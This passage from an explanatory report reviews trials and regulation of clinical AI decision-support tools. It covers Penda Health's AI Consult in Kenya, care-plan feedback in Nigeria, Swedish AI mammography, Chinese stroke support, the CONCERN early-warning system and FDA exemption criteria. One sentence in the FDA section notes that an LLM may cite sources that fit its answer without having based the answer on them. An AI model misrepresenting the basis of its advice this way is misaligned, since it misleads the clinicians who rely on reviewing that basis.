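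Among clinicians with AI, the share of visits in which the first check gave a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, while it barely changed in the other group. Korom and colleagues see this as evidence that clinicians were learning from the tool. That is plausible, although some may have learned mainly what to type to avoid a red alert. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI and 13.0 without, a difference of more than an hour over 20 patients.

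In follow-up calls after eight days, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. The difference was not significant, and fewer than 40% of patients answered. Patients' behaviour can also be a poor guide to the quality of care. Those whose drugs the physicians judged inappropriate were less likely than others to seek care elsewhere (7.9% compared with 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

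### Care plans checked against the patient

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested whether better notes mean better decisions. Health workers at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria drafted a care plan for each patient, then received feedback from an LLM and could revise the plan. A physician at the clinic, who also examined and treated the patient, assessed both plans without knowing which one came after the feedback. The researchers also ran laboratory tests for common conditions, and academic physicians later reviewed some of the notes.

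The health workers liked the feedback and changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients. The academic physicians, who saw only the notes, rated the revised plans more highly, but the physicians who had seen the patients found little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. After the AI's feedback, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more such tests for urinary infections and anaemia. They did not detect significantly more cases of the conditions tested.

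The two groups of physicians could disagree because examining a patient can reveal more than reading the plans. Suppose a health worker plans a malaria test and paracetamol for a woman with a fever, and the AI's feedback adds a urine test, a blood count and advice on when to return. The second plan looks more thorough on paper, but a physician who has looked in her ear and found an infection knows that both plans miss it.

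The laboratory results, which don't depend on anyone's opinion of a plan, give little support to the academic physicians' more favourable view for the conditions they cover. Still, the academic physicians were not necessarily wrong. They may have known the guidelines better than the physicians at the clinics, or given more credit for precautions that rarely matter but occasionally save someone.

The Nairobi study's raters also saw only notes, so the 13% reduction in treatment errors they found could correspond to a much smaller improvement in whether patients got the treatment they needed. The Nigerian study doesn't refute the Nairobi one, because it covered just two clinics and a different tool, and its health workers may have drafted their first plans less carefully knowing that feedback was coming.

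### When clinicians stop using the tool

Shaked is a decision-support system built on several LLMs. Its developers say it has shortened admission at Rambam hospital in Haifa by an hour and the wait for specialist consultations by 25 minutes, according to Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026). *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports less encouraging results from a four-week study in *Nature Medicine*. The study compared two parallel emergency units, one with Shaked and one without, and included 1,138 patients in total. Patients stayed 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were about nine minutes faster with Shaked, but the difference was not statistically significant.

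The advice seemed good, since expert reviewers considered 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate. But doctors' use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the study. The odds that a doctor would open it also fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift. At that rate, a doctor who used it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift would use it for about 29% after four hours and 10% after eight.

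Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue. Fatigue may well explain the pattern within a shift, though doctors could also have had more patients waiting later in the shift. It doesn't explain why use fell from week to week, unless shifts were getting longer. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have learned which cases were worth opening the system for. The odds of their opening it were about three times as high when a case involved a radiology consultation. Such selective use could be sensible, but it relies on doctors recognising when they need help.

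A tool that runs automatically, like AI Consult's second version, avoids this problem, but clinicians can still disregard its alerts. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a later randomised trial in Penda's clinics by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice was justified in only 28.4% of cases. Complete refusals were too few to account for all the unjustified decisions, so many of those decisions must have involved clinicians who followed the advice only in part.

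### Monitoring after launch

Clinical AI tools still need monitoring after a study ends, because the tools, staff and patients all change. Regulators assign some of this work to manufacturers, but the clinic is better placed to see what its own clinicians did with the advice. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments, none of which reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the tool after launch. The title overstates this finding, because a hospital can have a procedure that researchers don't mention. Researchers also get little prompting from published guidance to mention one. Evans (2026) reviewed 32 guidance publications on developing and evaluating such tools and found none that suggested involving clinicians in monitoring after launch.

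*Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* retrospectively applied a readiness checklist to two AI deployments in Britain's National Health Service. At launch, paperwork on data protection and procurement was more complete than plans for monitoring the tool and rules for stopping it.

The most basic requirement is a log of what the AI advised, whether the clinician saw it and what they did next. Published studies rarely include such records. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, a systematic review of 50 studies, found only four that reported how often clinicians overrode alerts, with rates from 12% to 38%. A high override rate can mean that the alerts are bad, that clinicians dismiss them unread or that the display is faulty, so the log needs enough detail to distinguish these causes.

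In the Nairobi study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen died after a visit in which AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. The alerts did not yet display reliably, and the software did not record whether clinicians acknowledged them, so nobody can tell whether the clinician ignored the warnings or never saw them.

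Override logs record only the problems that the AI noticed, so clinics also need clinicians to review a random sample of visits, including those without an alert. In the Nairobi study, physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits where AI Consult's last check of the treatment was red, but also in 34% of those where it was green. For tests, the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour. A manager who looked only at red alerts would have missed many errors and learned almost nothing about whether clinicians were ordering the right tests. The physicians often disagreed, so it would be wise to have two people review at least some visits.

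Incident reports are better suited to rare, serious events, which a routine review might miss. Penda's staff filed 12 during the study, seven of them in the AI group. Three of those seven concerned cases where AI Consult had failed to suggest something safer, including one in which a woman in early pregnancy received a drug she should not have taken. But a lack of reports is weak evidence that a tool is safe, because most errors never become incidents. Staff filed about one report for every 3,300 visits, while the physicians' ratings imply a treatment error in roughly every second visit.

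Every change of model or prompt calls for a new check, which is more pressing for AI Consult because it can easily switch to a different LLM. Penda's silent mode is a good way to do this, because a clinic can run the new model in the background on real visits and have clinicians compare its alerts with the current model's before anyone relies on them. Reviewers would need to read about 880 replies from each model to reliably detect a rise in harmful advice from 8% to 12% of replies, if the two samples came from different visits. Running both models on the same visits could reduce that number.

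Alerts can also distort the data that hospitals use to check them. Wong and colleagues counted patients as having sepsis if they had signs of organ failure and their doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. If a false alarm leads a doctor to order both, the patient may meet the definition and the alarm will look correct. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the new model arrived. That is somewhat reassuring, but a hospital that monitors accuracy this way should have clinicians review some records.

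Finally, someone needs the authority to act on the results. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, lists which measurements should trigger action as an open research question. Meanwhile, a clinic can set its own limits before launch. For example, it might decide to withdraw a new model if reviewers judge more than 10% of its red alerts unsafe, and name the person who can switch it off that day.

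## Trials that measure what happens to patients

The surest way to find out whether AI improves patients' health is to randomise who gets it and follow the patients. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) found only 19 prospective randomised trials with real patients' data among 4,609 studies of LLMs. Of these studies, 1,857 used simulated scenarios, 1,704 used exam-style tasks and 1,048 used real patients' data. At least a quarter of the 4,609 studies had samples smaller than 30.

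Evaluations may be starting to use real patient data more often. Sivanathan and colleagues cite an earlier review of 519 evaluations, published up to early 2024, in which only 5% used data from real patient care. The figure in the newer review was 23%, but the two reviews may define real data differently. More trials are also under way. KeAi's *Clinical trials on AI language model use in digestive healthcare* (2026) describes a review that found 14 randomised trials of LLMs in digestive diseases, ten of which were still running.

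### A randomised trial in Kenyan primary care

The most informative trial of LLM advice so far took place in Penda Health's 16 clinics, just after the study of AI Consult's automatic alerts. Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use the tool and 51 to use the same record software without it. This was a cluster-randomised trial, which randomises whole groups, in this case all the patients of each clinician. If the researchers had randomised individual patients, each clinician would have treated some patients with the AI and others without it, and could have applied what they learned from it to the patients treated without it.

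The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, without knowing which of them were in the AI group. When a patient reported a problem, two Kenyan family physicians, also blinded, independently decided whether it was a treatment failure. Failures included a return to primary care with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to hospital or emergency care, and adverse events such as death. They also included missed diagnoses and inappropriate prescriptions, which are faults in care, so treatment failure was not purely a patient outcome.

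The researchers lost touch with only 90 patients during follow-up, whereas fewer than 40% had answered the calls in the earlier study. But the analysis leaves out about 560 patients who saw more than one clinical officer, some of them at follow-up reviews, so it may have missed a few who were doing badly.

The trial did not show that AI Consult reduced treatment failure. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). That is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

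Patients had 33 serious adverse events (27 hospital admissions and six deaths), and reviewers attributed none to the AI. Among the patients in the analysis, 14 in the AI group and 17 in the other group died or were admitted to hospital. With so few events, the odds of death or admission could be anywhere from 70% lower to almost twice as high with AI. Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe in their abstract but acknowledge later in the paper that the trial could not rule out rare severe harms.

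### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

The raw figures slightly favour care without AI, while the adjusted figures favour care with it. A likely reason is that the two groups had a different mix of clinics. The researchers randomised clinicians in blocks, apparently without balancing the groups within each clinic. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with AI and 401 saw one without. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585.

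If some clinics have sicker patients, or patients who are quicker to come back, an uneven spread of those patients between the groups being compared can hide a benefit or even make it look like harm. The table shows this for two invented clinics.

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 9 of 1,000 (0.9%) | 36 of 3,000 (1.2%) |
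| Both clinics | 99 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 76 of 4,000 (1.9%) |

AI lowers the failure rate by a quarter in each clinic. The overall failure rate is still higher with AI, because three-quarters of the patients in the AI group attend the clinic where failures are more common. This is Simpson's paradox. An adjusted analysis avoids it by comparing patients within the same clinic.

The trial's statistical model also allowed for differences between clinicians. One clinician with many patients and an unusually high failure rate could raise the AI group's raw failure rate considerably but would affect the adjusted result less.

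The adjusted result is the better guide because it was the main analysis and the imbalance between clinics was large. But it relies on a statistical model, and there were only 196 failures across 16 clinics and 103 clinicians. Further adjustment for factors such as patients' age and clinicians' experience changed the odds ratio to 0.72 (0.50 to 1.03), which was still not statistically significant. The estimates favoured AI in 14 of the 16 clinics, but these are not independent confirmations because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

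### Better notes, similar prescriptions

Experts reviewed the records of 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were about 1.7 times as high with AI. As in the earlier Penda study, the experts rated what clinicians had written down, so part of the difference may come from fuller notes.

Specific decisions changed much less. Among patients with a fever of at least 38°C, clinicians made the correct decision about antibiotics for 42% with AI and 46% without. With AI, 20% of malaria prescriptions were given without a positive test, compared with 24% without AI. Neither difference was statistically significant, but only 315 patients had such a fever and 59 received malaria drugs, so the trial could have missed moderate improvements. Still, the pattern resembles the one in the Nigerian clinics, where the care plans seemed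 better when judged on paper than when judged by physicians who had examined the patients.

Spending on antibiotics was 15 US cents lower per patient with AI (95% confidence interval 4 to 25 cents), while running the LLM cost about 4 cents. The 4 cents exclude the cost of building, integrating and maintaining the tool, and the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance, so this does not prove that the tool saves money. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the much longer visits in the earlier study did not recur.

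### Why treatment failure did not clearly fall

One possible explanation is that clinicians did not act on the advice. Experts who reviewed this trial's red alerts considered little of the AI's advice unsafe but most of the clinicians' responses to it unjustified. Poor responses to good advice therefore seem to have been a bigger problem than bad advice. In the earlier study, treatment errors fell clearly only after Penda began coaching clinicians, and this trial added no incentives to use the tool. But clinicians must have acted on some of the advice, since the notes improved.

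Many patients would also have recovered whatever the clinician did. About 60% had a febrile or infectious illness. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, co-author Alastair Denniston points out that when illnesses clear up on their own, even much better clinical reasoning may barely change outcomes.

The error rates from the earlier study suggest how large this effect is. Physicians found treatment errors in 57% of visits without AI, but only 2% of the trial's control patients had a treatment failure. Even if every failure came from a treatment error, only about one in 28 visits with an error would have led to a failure. If AI reduced treatment failures by the same 13% as it reduced treatment errors, it would prevent 2.6 failures per 1,000 patients.

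Agweyu and colleagues note that two weeks may have been too short to see some benefits. Untreated high blood pressure, for example, does its damage over years. But if the AI had improved care for such conditions, clinicians using it should already have diagnosed and treated more patients. Instead, they newly diagnosed hypertension in 132 patients and started treatment in 23 of them, compared with 153 and 36 without AI. They also tested slightly fewer people for diabetes. These differences may be due to chance, but they give no reason to expect that longer follow-up would have shown a benefit for either condition.

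The two groups may also have been too similar. Clinicians in both groups worked in the same clinics and could share ideas, and many in the control group had probably used an earlier version of AI Consult. A configuration error also briefly gave some of them the new version. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that Penda's high standards left little room for improvement, but this is hard to reconcile with the error rates in the earlier study.

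### How the benefit shrinks on its way to the patient

Suppose that treatment fails in 20 of every 1,000 patients. In an invented but plausible case, 30% of those failures, or 6, result from decisions that a clinician could have corrected. The AI flags 60% of those decisions, which leaves 3.6 failures that it could help prevent. Clinicians act on half of these warnings:

20 × 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 1.8 failures prevented per 1,000 patients

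The failure rate falls from 2.0% to 1.82%, a 9% reduction, even though the AI catches most of the bad decisions. If the AI's own mistakes cause 0.5 new failures per 1,000, the net reduction is only 1.3 per 1,000.

If a newer model than the trial's GPT-4o flagged 90% of the bad decisions, it would prevent 2.7 failures per 1,000 in this example. Getting clinicians to act on 90% of GPT-4o's warnings would prevent slightly more, 3.2 per 1,000. Neither change could prevent more than 6 of the 20 failures per 1,000, because the other 14 aren't caused by correctable decisions.

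### How many patients a trial needs

The size of the expected effect determines how large a trial must be. For two equal groups with failure rates p₁ and p₂, the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real difference, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

To detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, a trial needs 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) / 0.005², or about 11,000 patients per group. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of patients needed, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

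A cluster-randomised trial needs even more patients. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so each one adds less information. Researchers therefore multiply the sample size by a design effect of 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of patients per clinician and ρ measures how alike their results are. Agweyu and colleagues assumed a design effect of 1.5. With about 90 patients per clinician, that implies a ρ of only 0.006, so even a slight similarity increases the required sample by half.

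| Effect to detect | Failures prevented per 1,000 | Patients per group | With a design effect of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invented example | 1.8 | 91,000 | 136,000 |
| The same, if clinicians act on every warning | 3.6 | 22,000 | 32,000 |
| A fall from 2.0% to 1.5% | 5 | 11,000 | 16,000 |
| The same as the second row, if the AI also flags every bad decision | 6 | 7,300 | 11,000 |
| The trial's own assumption, a fall from 2.0% to 1.0% | 10 | 2,300 | 3,500 |

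The researchers planned for 9,000 patients in total, which was more than enough to detect the effect they assumed, even with 10% lost to follow-up. But their assumption was very optimistic. In the invented example, even a perfect AI with clinicians who always followed its advice would fall well short of halving the failure rate. With about 4,700 patients per group, the trial had roughly a one in three chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, and less than a one in ten chance of detecting a fall to 1.82%.

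Agweyu and colleagues partly blame the inconclusive result on a lower failure rate than they expected. But the control group's rate was 2.0%, the same rate they used in their sample-size calculation, so the problem was that they hoped for too large an effect. The result is evidence against an effect that large, because an odds ratio of 0.5 lies just outside the confidence interval. A smaller benefit remains quite possible, as does no benefit.

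Deaths and hospital admissions would be more convincing outcomes than treatment failures, but they are much rarer. Two outside academics calculated that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in deaths and admissions, and the researchers decided not to extend the study. A trial could be smaller if it enrolled patients at higher risk. If treatment failed in 10% of patients and AI again prevented 9% of failures, each group would need about 17,000 patients before adjusting for clustering, instead of 91,000.

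### AI-supported mammography in Sweden

It is easier to link AI to an outcome in breast screening because the AI helps with one decision about one disease, and cancer registries later record many of the cases that screening missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results of a Swedish trial that randomised about 106,000 women.

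Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software called Transpara first gave each woman's scans a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of women at each score. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues justify this division in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* by citing earlier studies of stored scans, in which the highest-scoring tenth contained 87% to 90% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening and 45% of those found between screenings.

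Radiologists saw the AI's score for every scan. When a scan scored 8 or more, they first read it unaided and then looked at the AI's marks on suspicious areas. They had instructions to recall women with the highest 1% of scores for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. At least one radiologist read every scan, so the AI never cleared a woman by itself.

The counts of readings and of cancers found at screening come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

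| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, either before the next screening or within two years. They are often more aggressive than cancers found at screening, so their rate is a better guide to women's health than the number of cancers detected. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, in The ASCO Post, reports an absolute difference of 0.21 per 1,000 women, or about one fewer interval cancer for every 4,800 women screened.

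The trial's main aim was to show non-inferiority, meaning that care with AI was not worse by more than a set margin. The researchers decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in return for a lighter workload, and the upper limit of 18% falls just within that margin. The trial is therefore good evidence that this method can cut readings by 44% without a large increase in missed cancers.

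The trial does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) says that it does. The largest difference was in aggressive subtypes, with 43 cancers in the AI group and 59 in the other group. By a simple test, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine.

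Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it can rise even if interval cancers don't fall. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. If screening had found only 11 more cancers, matching the drop in interval cancers, sensitivity would have risen from 73.8% to about 77% rather than 80.5%.

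Some of the other 65 cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, so AI only brought their diagnosis forward. Others might never have caused symptoms, and finding those would be overdiagnosis, which exposes women to unnecessary treatment. Chance may also have played a part. It is fairly reassuring that most of the additional invasive cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and that the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts did not increase. Results from later screening rounds should help, because if AI mainly found cancers earlier, the AI group should have fewer in those rounds.

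The Swedish trial was more than ten times as large as the Kenyan one but recorded slightly fewer events (175 interval cancers compared with 196 treatment failures), so its confidence interval is not much narrower. It reached a clearer conclusion largely because it tested whether AI could save work without doing much harm.

The radiologists who read the scans all worked in one hospital unit, and most were experienced. Less experienced radiologists might miss more when reading alone, or rely more heavily on the AI's score. The trial also used only one AI product and one type of mammography machine.

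### Fewer vascular events after stroke in China

*Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality* (Zhang, Ding and Jing, 2026) reports one of the most favourable results for patients. The trial randomised 77 Chinese hospitals with 21,603 patients who had recently had an ischaemic stroke, in which a blockage cuts off blood to part of the brain. In 38 of the hospitals, AI analysed brain scans, and the decision support system classified the cause of the stroke and recommended evidence-based treatments.

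Within three months, 2.9% of patients in these hospitals and 3.9% in the others had a new stroke, a heart attack or a fatal vascular event. The adjusted risk was 26% lower in these hospitals (95% confidence interval 7% to 42%), and the difference persisted at 12 months (4.0% versus 5.5%). Serious bleeding, the main danger of many drugs that prevent strokes, was not significantly more common.

The Chinese trial's estimated relative benefit is close to the 23% in Kenya. It recorded 736 events within three months, nearly four times as many as the Kenyan trial, which is a large part of why its result was statistically significant. A benefit of this size is more believable after a stroke, because the right preventive drugs directly reduce the risk of another one, but these two trials alone don't show that decision support works for strokes and fails in primary care.

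The reason for such a large effect is less clear. Hospitals with the system delivered 91.4% of recommended care steps, compared with 89.8% in the others. With about 7.6 applicable steps per patient, that is roughly 120 more steps per 1,000 patients, alongside 10 fewer vascular events. Preventing one event for every 12 extra steps would be a remarkably large effect for ordinary preventive care over three months. The system may have improved decisions that these measures do not cover, such as matching the treatment to the cause of the stroke.

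The trial is strong evidence for the whole programme, but it cannot isolate the AI's contribution because other parts of the programme may also have helped. The American Heart Association's *GOLDEN BRIDGE II* describes the intervention as multifaceted and the trial as open-label (staff knew which hospitals had the system). According to the BMJ Group, doctors in the AI hospitals received training in the system, and differences in later outpatient care might also have affected the results. A Beijing technology company was among the funders.

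NeuroNews' *AI-based clinical decision support system reduces new vascular events and mortality* (2025) reported from a conference that the system also reduced deaths. The published paper found no significant difference in deaths or disability. The reduction in vascular events could still be real, because many patients were already disabled by their first stroke, and ten fewer events per 1,000 patients would barely change the overall rates of death and disability.

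### Earlier warnings on American hospital wards

Nurses often notice that a hospital patient is in trouble before the vital signs change, and they respond by checking the patient more often and writing more notes. CONCERN, an early warning system, looks for these patterns in the record and gives each patient a green, yellow or red score, which it updates every hour. The score appears on the whole team's patient list without interrupting anyone.

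*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024; later published in *Nature Medicine*) reports a trial that randomised 74 units in four hospitals and analysed 60,893 hospital stays. There were 181 deaths among 33,024 stays with the early warning score (0.55%) and 265 among 27,869 without it (0.95%). After adjustment, the risk of death was 36% lower with the score (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%). Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports that the average stay was also more than half a day shorter.

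Unplanned transfers to intensive care were 25% more common with the score. The extra transfers could be how the system saves lives, if staff move deteriorating patients while treatment can still help. A trial that used intensive care transfers as its main measure of harm could have concluded that the system harms patients.

The 36% is less certain because of how the researchers counted deaths. Their analysis followed each patient only until the first serious event. If a patient had an unplanned transfer to intensive care and died there a week later, the death did not count. The score led to more transfers, so it may have removed some deaths from the count without preventing them. Sepsis also ended follow-up, but it was slightly less common with the score, which would have kept more deaths in the count.

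The researchers also excluded patients who had an order not to resuscitate before any such event. If red scores prompted doctors to discuss these orders earlier, the trial would have excluded more dying patients from the AI group. The difference is about 4 deaths per 1,000 stays, so a small increase in these exclusions could matter. Comparing all deaths in hospital, including those after a transfer or an order not to resuscitate, would show how many lives the system saved.

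The result also stands out because similar warning systems, based on vital signs and laboratory results, have had mixed success, according to NEJM Journal Watch. CONCERN may do better because it picks up worries that nurses already have and shows them to doctors who can act on them. Like the Swedish and Chinese systems, it does not write advice in prose, so its success is weak evidence on whether an LLM's recommendations would save lives on the same wards.

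## Evidence required by United States regulators

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. Software counts as a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, but Congress has exempted some decision-support software. The FDA requires no proof that exempt software works. For software that is a device, the evidence required depends on the route to market, and nearly all AI devices have taken the route that requires the least evidence.

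### The four criteria for exemption

The exemption dates from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The law firm Covington lists its four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns or signals from equipment such as monitors.
2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, about a patient or in general.
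3. It is intended to support or give recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, and so not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

None of the exemption criteria requires the advice to be correct, so a tool could be exempt and still do badly on a benchmark such as NOHARM.

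The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the criteria. It replaced a stricter 2022 version on 6 January. Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, said the change would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The FDA did not ask for public comment first, which is unusual for changes of this size, according to Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026). The table draws mainly on their comparison of the two versions.

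| Subject | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| One recommendation instead of a list | Makes the software a device | FDA will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate |
| Risk score for a specific disease | Makes the software a device | FDA will not enforce the rules for some scores |
| Information about a patient (criterion 2) | What clinicians normally discuss | Also other information, if accepted sources support its relevance |
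| Urgent decisions | Fail criterion 3 | Weigh against the software under criterion 4; in FDA's examples, fail both |
| Automation bias | Discussed under criterion 3 | Discussed under criterion 4 |
| Explaining how the software works | Detailed disclosure | A summary that puts the most useful information first |

The first two changes are enforcement discretion, meaning the FDA still considers the software a device but chooses not to apply the rules. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* says that software with a single recommendation can now be "non-device", but Covington reads the change as enforcement discretion, as do Gonzalez and Newberger. The difference matters to a company planning years ahead because the FDA can withdraw its discretion without a change in the law.

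The guidance doesn't define when only one option is clinically appropriate. If two antibiotics would suit a urinary infection equally well, a tool that names just one of them would seem to fall outside the policy. The guidance also doesn't specify how far ahead a risk score must predict to avoid review. The FDA would not review a tool that predicts heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The same tool would need review if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours, or if it used genetic variants without established relevance.

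The FDA has moved its concern about automation bias to criterion 4, where it now considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is when judging whether a clinician can really review the advice. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) describes this as walking back the concern, but the move changes little in practice, since failing any one criterion makes the software a device. Cooley objects that the FDA's only source on automation bias is a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. The objection to the citation is fair, but newer experiments with clinicians on prepared cases support the concern.

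### Applying the criteria to three tools

The table applies the criteria to three typical products. The FDA could judge a particular product differently, since much depends on its design and its maker's claims.

| Criterion | LLM assistant that cites sources to a doctor | Sepsis alarm | Chatbot that advises patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No images or signals | Met if it handles only text | Met with occasional readings, not with continuous monitoring | Met if it handles only text |
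| 2. Medical information | Met | Probably met | Met |
| 3. Recommendations to a professional | Met, or covered by discretion | Not met, because the output is specific and urgent | Not met, because the user is a patient |
| 4. Basis open to review | Arguable | Not met, because there is too little time | Not met |

An assistant that links its answers to guidelines and journal articles is close to what the exemption describes. But the FDA also recommends a plain-language description of the software's inputs and underlying algorithm, and nobody can fully explain how an LLM arrives at a particular answer. The same assistant may get both routine and urgent questions, and the urgent use is much harder to defend under criterion 4. The assistant would also fail criterion 1 if it read a scan. Covington notes that the guidance does not directly address AI, including chatbots for clinicians.

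The sepsis alarm is more clearly device software. According to Cooley, the FDA's examples of device software include software whose recommendations require an immediate response, for example within 24 hours. Showing the nurse which vital signs raised the score would not make the alarm exempt.

A chatbot for patients cannot use the exemption, however good its sources are. It is a device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. The FDA says its existing digital health policies apply to patient software that meets the definition of a device. Covington notes that the 2026 guidance sets no new policy for health chatbots or symptom checkers. Commercial chatbots do not currently fall under the FDA's purview, according to MedTech Dive. This is odd because a specialised product that advises doctors has to fit an exemption, while a general chatbot can give much the same advice to patients,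 who are less able to judge it.

### Why the exemption depends on a clinician's review

The exemption in effect treats software like a textbook. The FDA does not review textbooks, even though one can contain a dangerous dose, because a licensed professional reads the reasoning, judges whether it fits the patient and is responsible for the decision. If the professional cannot see the basis for the software's advice or has no time to check it, the software is effectively making the decision, and the case for testing it before use is much stronger.

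This argument assumes that clinicians who can review the basis will do so and will notice any errors. The criteria do not require a company to show either, for instance by planting errors in the advice and counting how many its users catch. A doctor who spent three minutes on each of five cited articles would need 15 minutes, as long as many appointments. Checking citations also can't reveal a recommendation that the software left out, and omissions made up most of the severe errors on NOHARM. An LLM may also cite sources that fit its answer without having based the answer on them, in which case the doctor isn't reviewing the actual basis.

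Clinicians seem uneasy about this responsibility. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reported in October that provider groups are lobbying the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. The groups argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate these tools.

### Three routes to market

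The FDA sorts devices into class I (low risk), class II (moderate) and class III (high). AI devices reach the market by three main routes. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted how many of the 691 AI devices listed up to 2023 took each route.

| Route | For | What the company must show | AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Devices similar to one already on the market | "Substantial equivalence" to the earlier device | 668 |
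| De Novo | New kinds of device with low or moderate risk | Safety and effectiveness in their own right | 20 |
| Premarket approval | High-risk devices | Safety and effectiveness, with clinical evidence | 3 |

Substantial equivalence means that the new device has the same intended use as the earlier one and that any technical differences do not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. The company often submits performance results, such as accuracy on stored scans, but usually doesn't need a trial with patients. Of the 368 devices whose public summaries described a study, six had a randomised trial.

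Small losses in performance can add up over several generations of devices. Suppose the first device of its kind finds 90% of cancers, and the FDA accepts each successor that comes within 3 percentage points of the one before. The fourth successor could find only 78%, even though each comparison was within the margin. This example shows a risk of the method rather than the usual case, because reviewers can ask for more data than the comparison alone.

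The De Novo route avoids this problem because there is no earlier device to compare with. The FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that checks retinal photographs for diabetic damage, through this route in 2018 after a study of 900 patients in primary care. Once the FDA authorises such a device, competitors can use it as the earlier device in their own 510(k) applications, so the first company pays for much of the evidence.

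This may be one reason companies hesitate to submit LLM products. "No one really wants to be the guinea pig," Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive. The publication also reported that by September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI. The LLM assistants that hundreds of thousands of American clinicians consult therefore lack FDA authorisation.

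The FDA has given breakthrough designation to a few generative tools, including two that interpret chest X-rays and draft reports. This designation speeds up the agency's work with a company but is not permission to sell. A pilot programme called TEMPO goes further by letting companies collect real-world data without prior authorisation. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioural therapy by phone.

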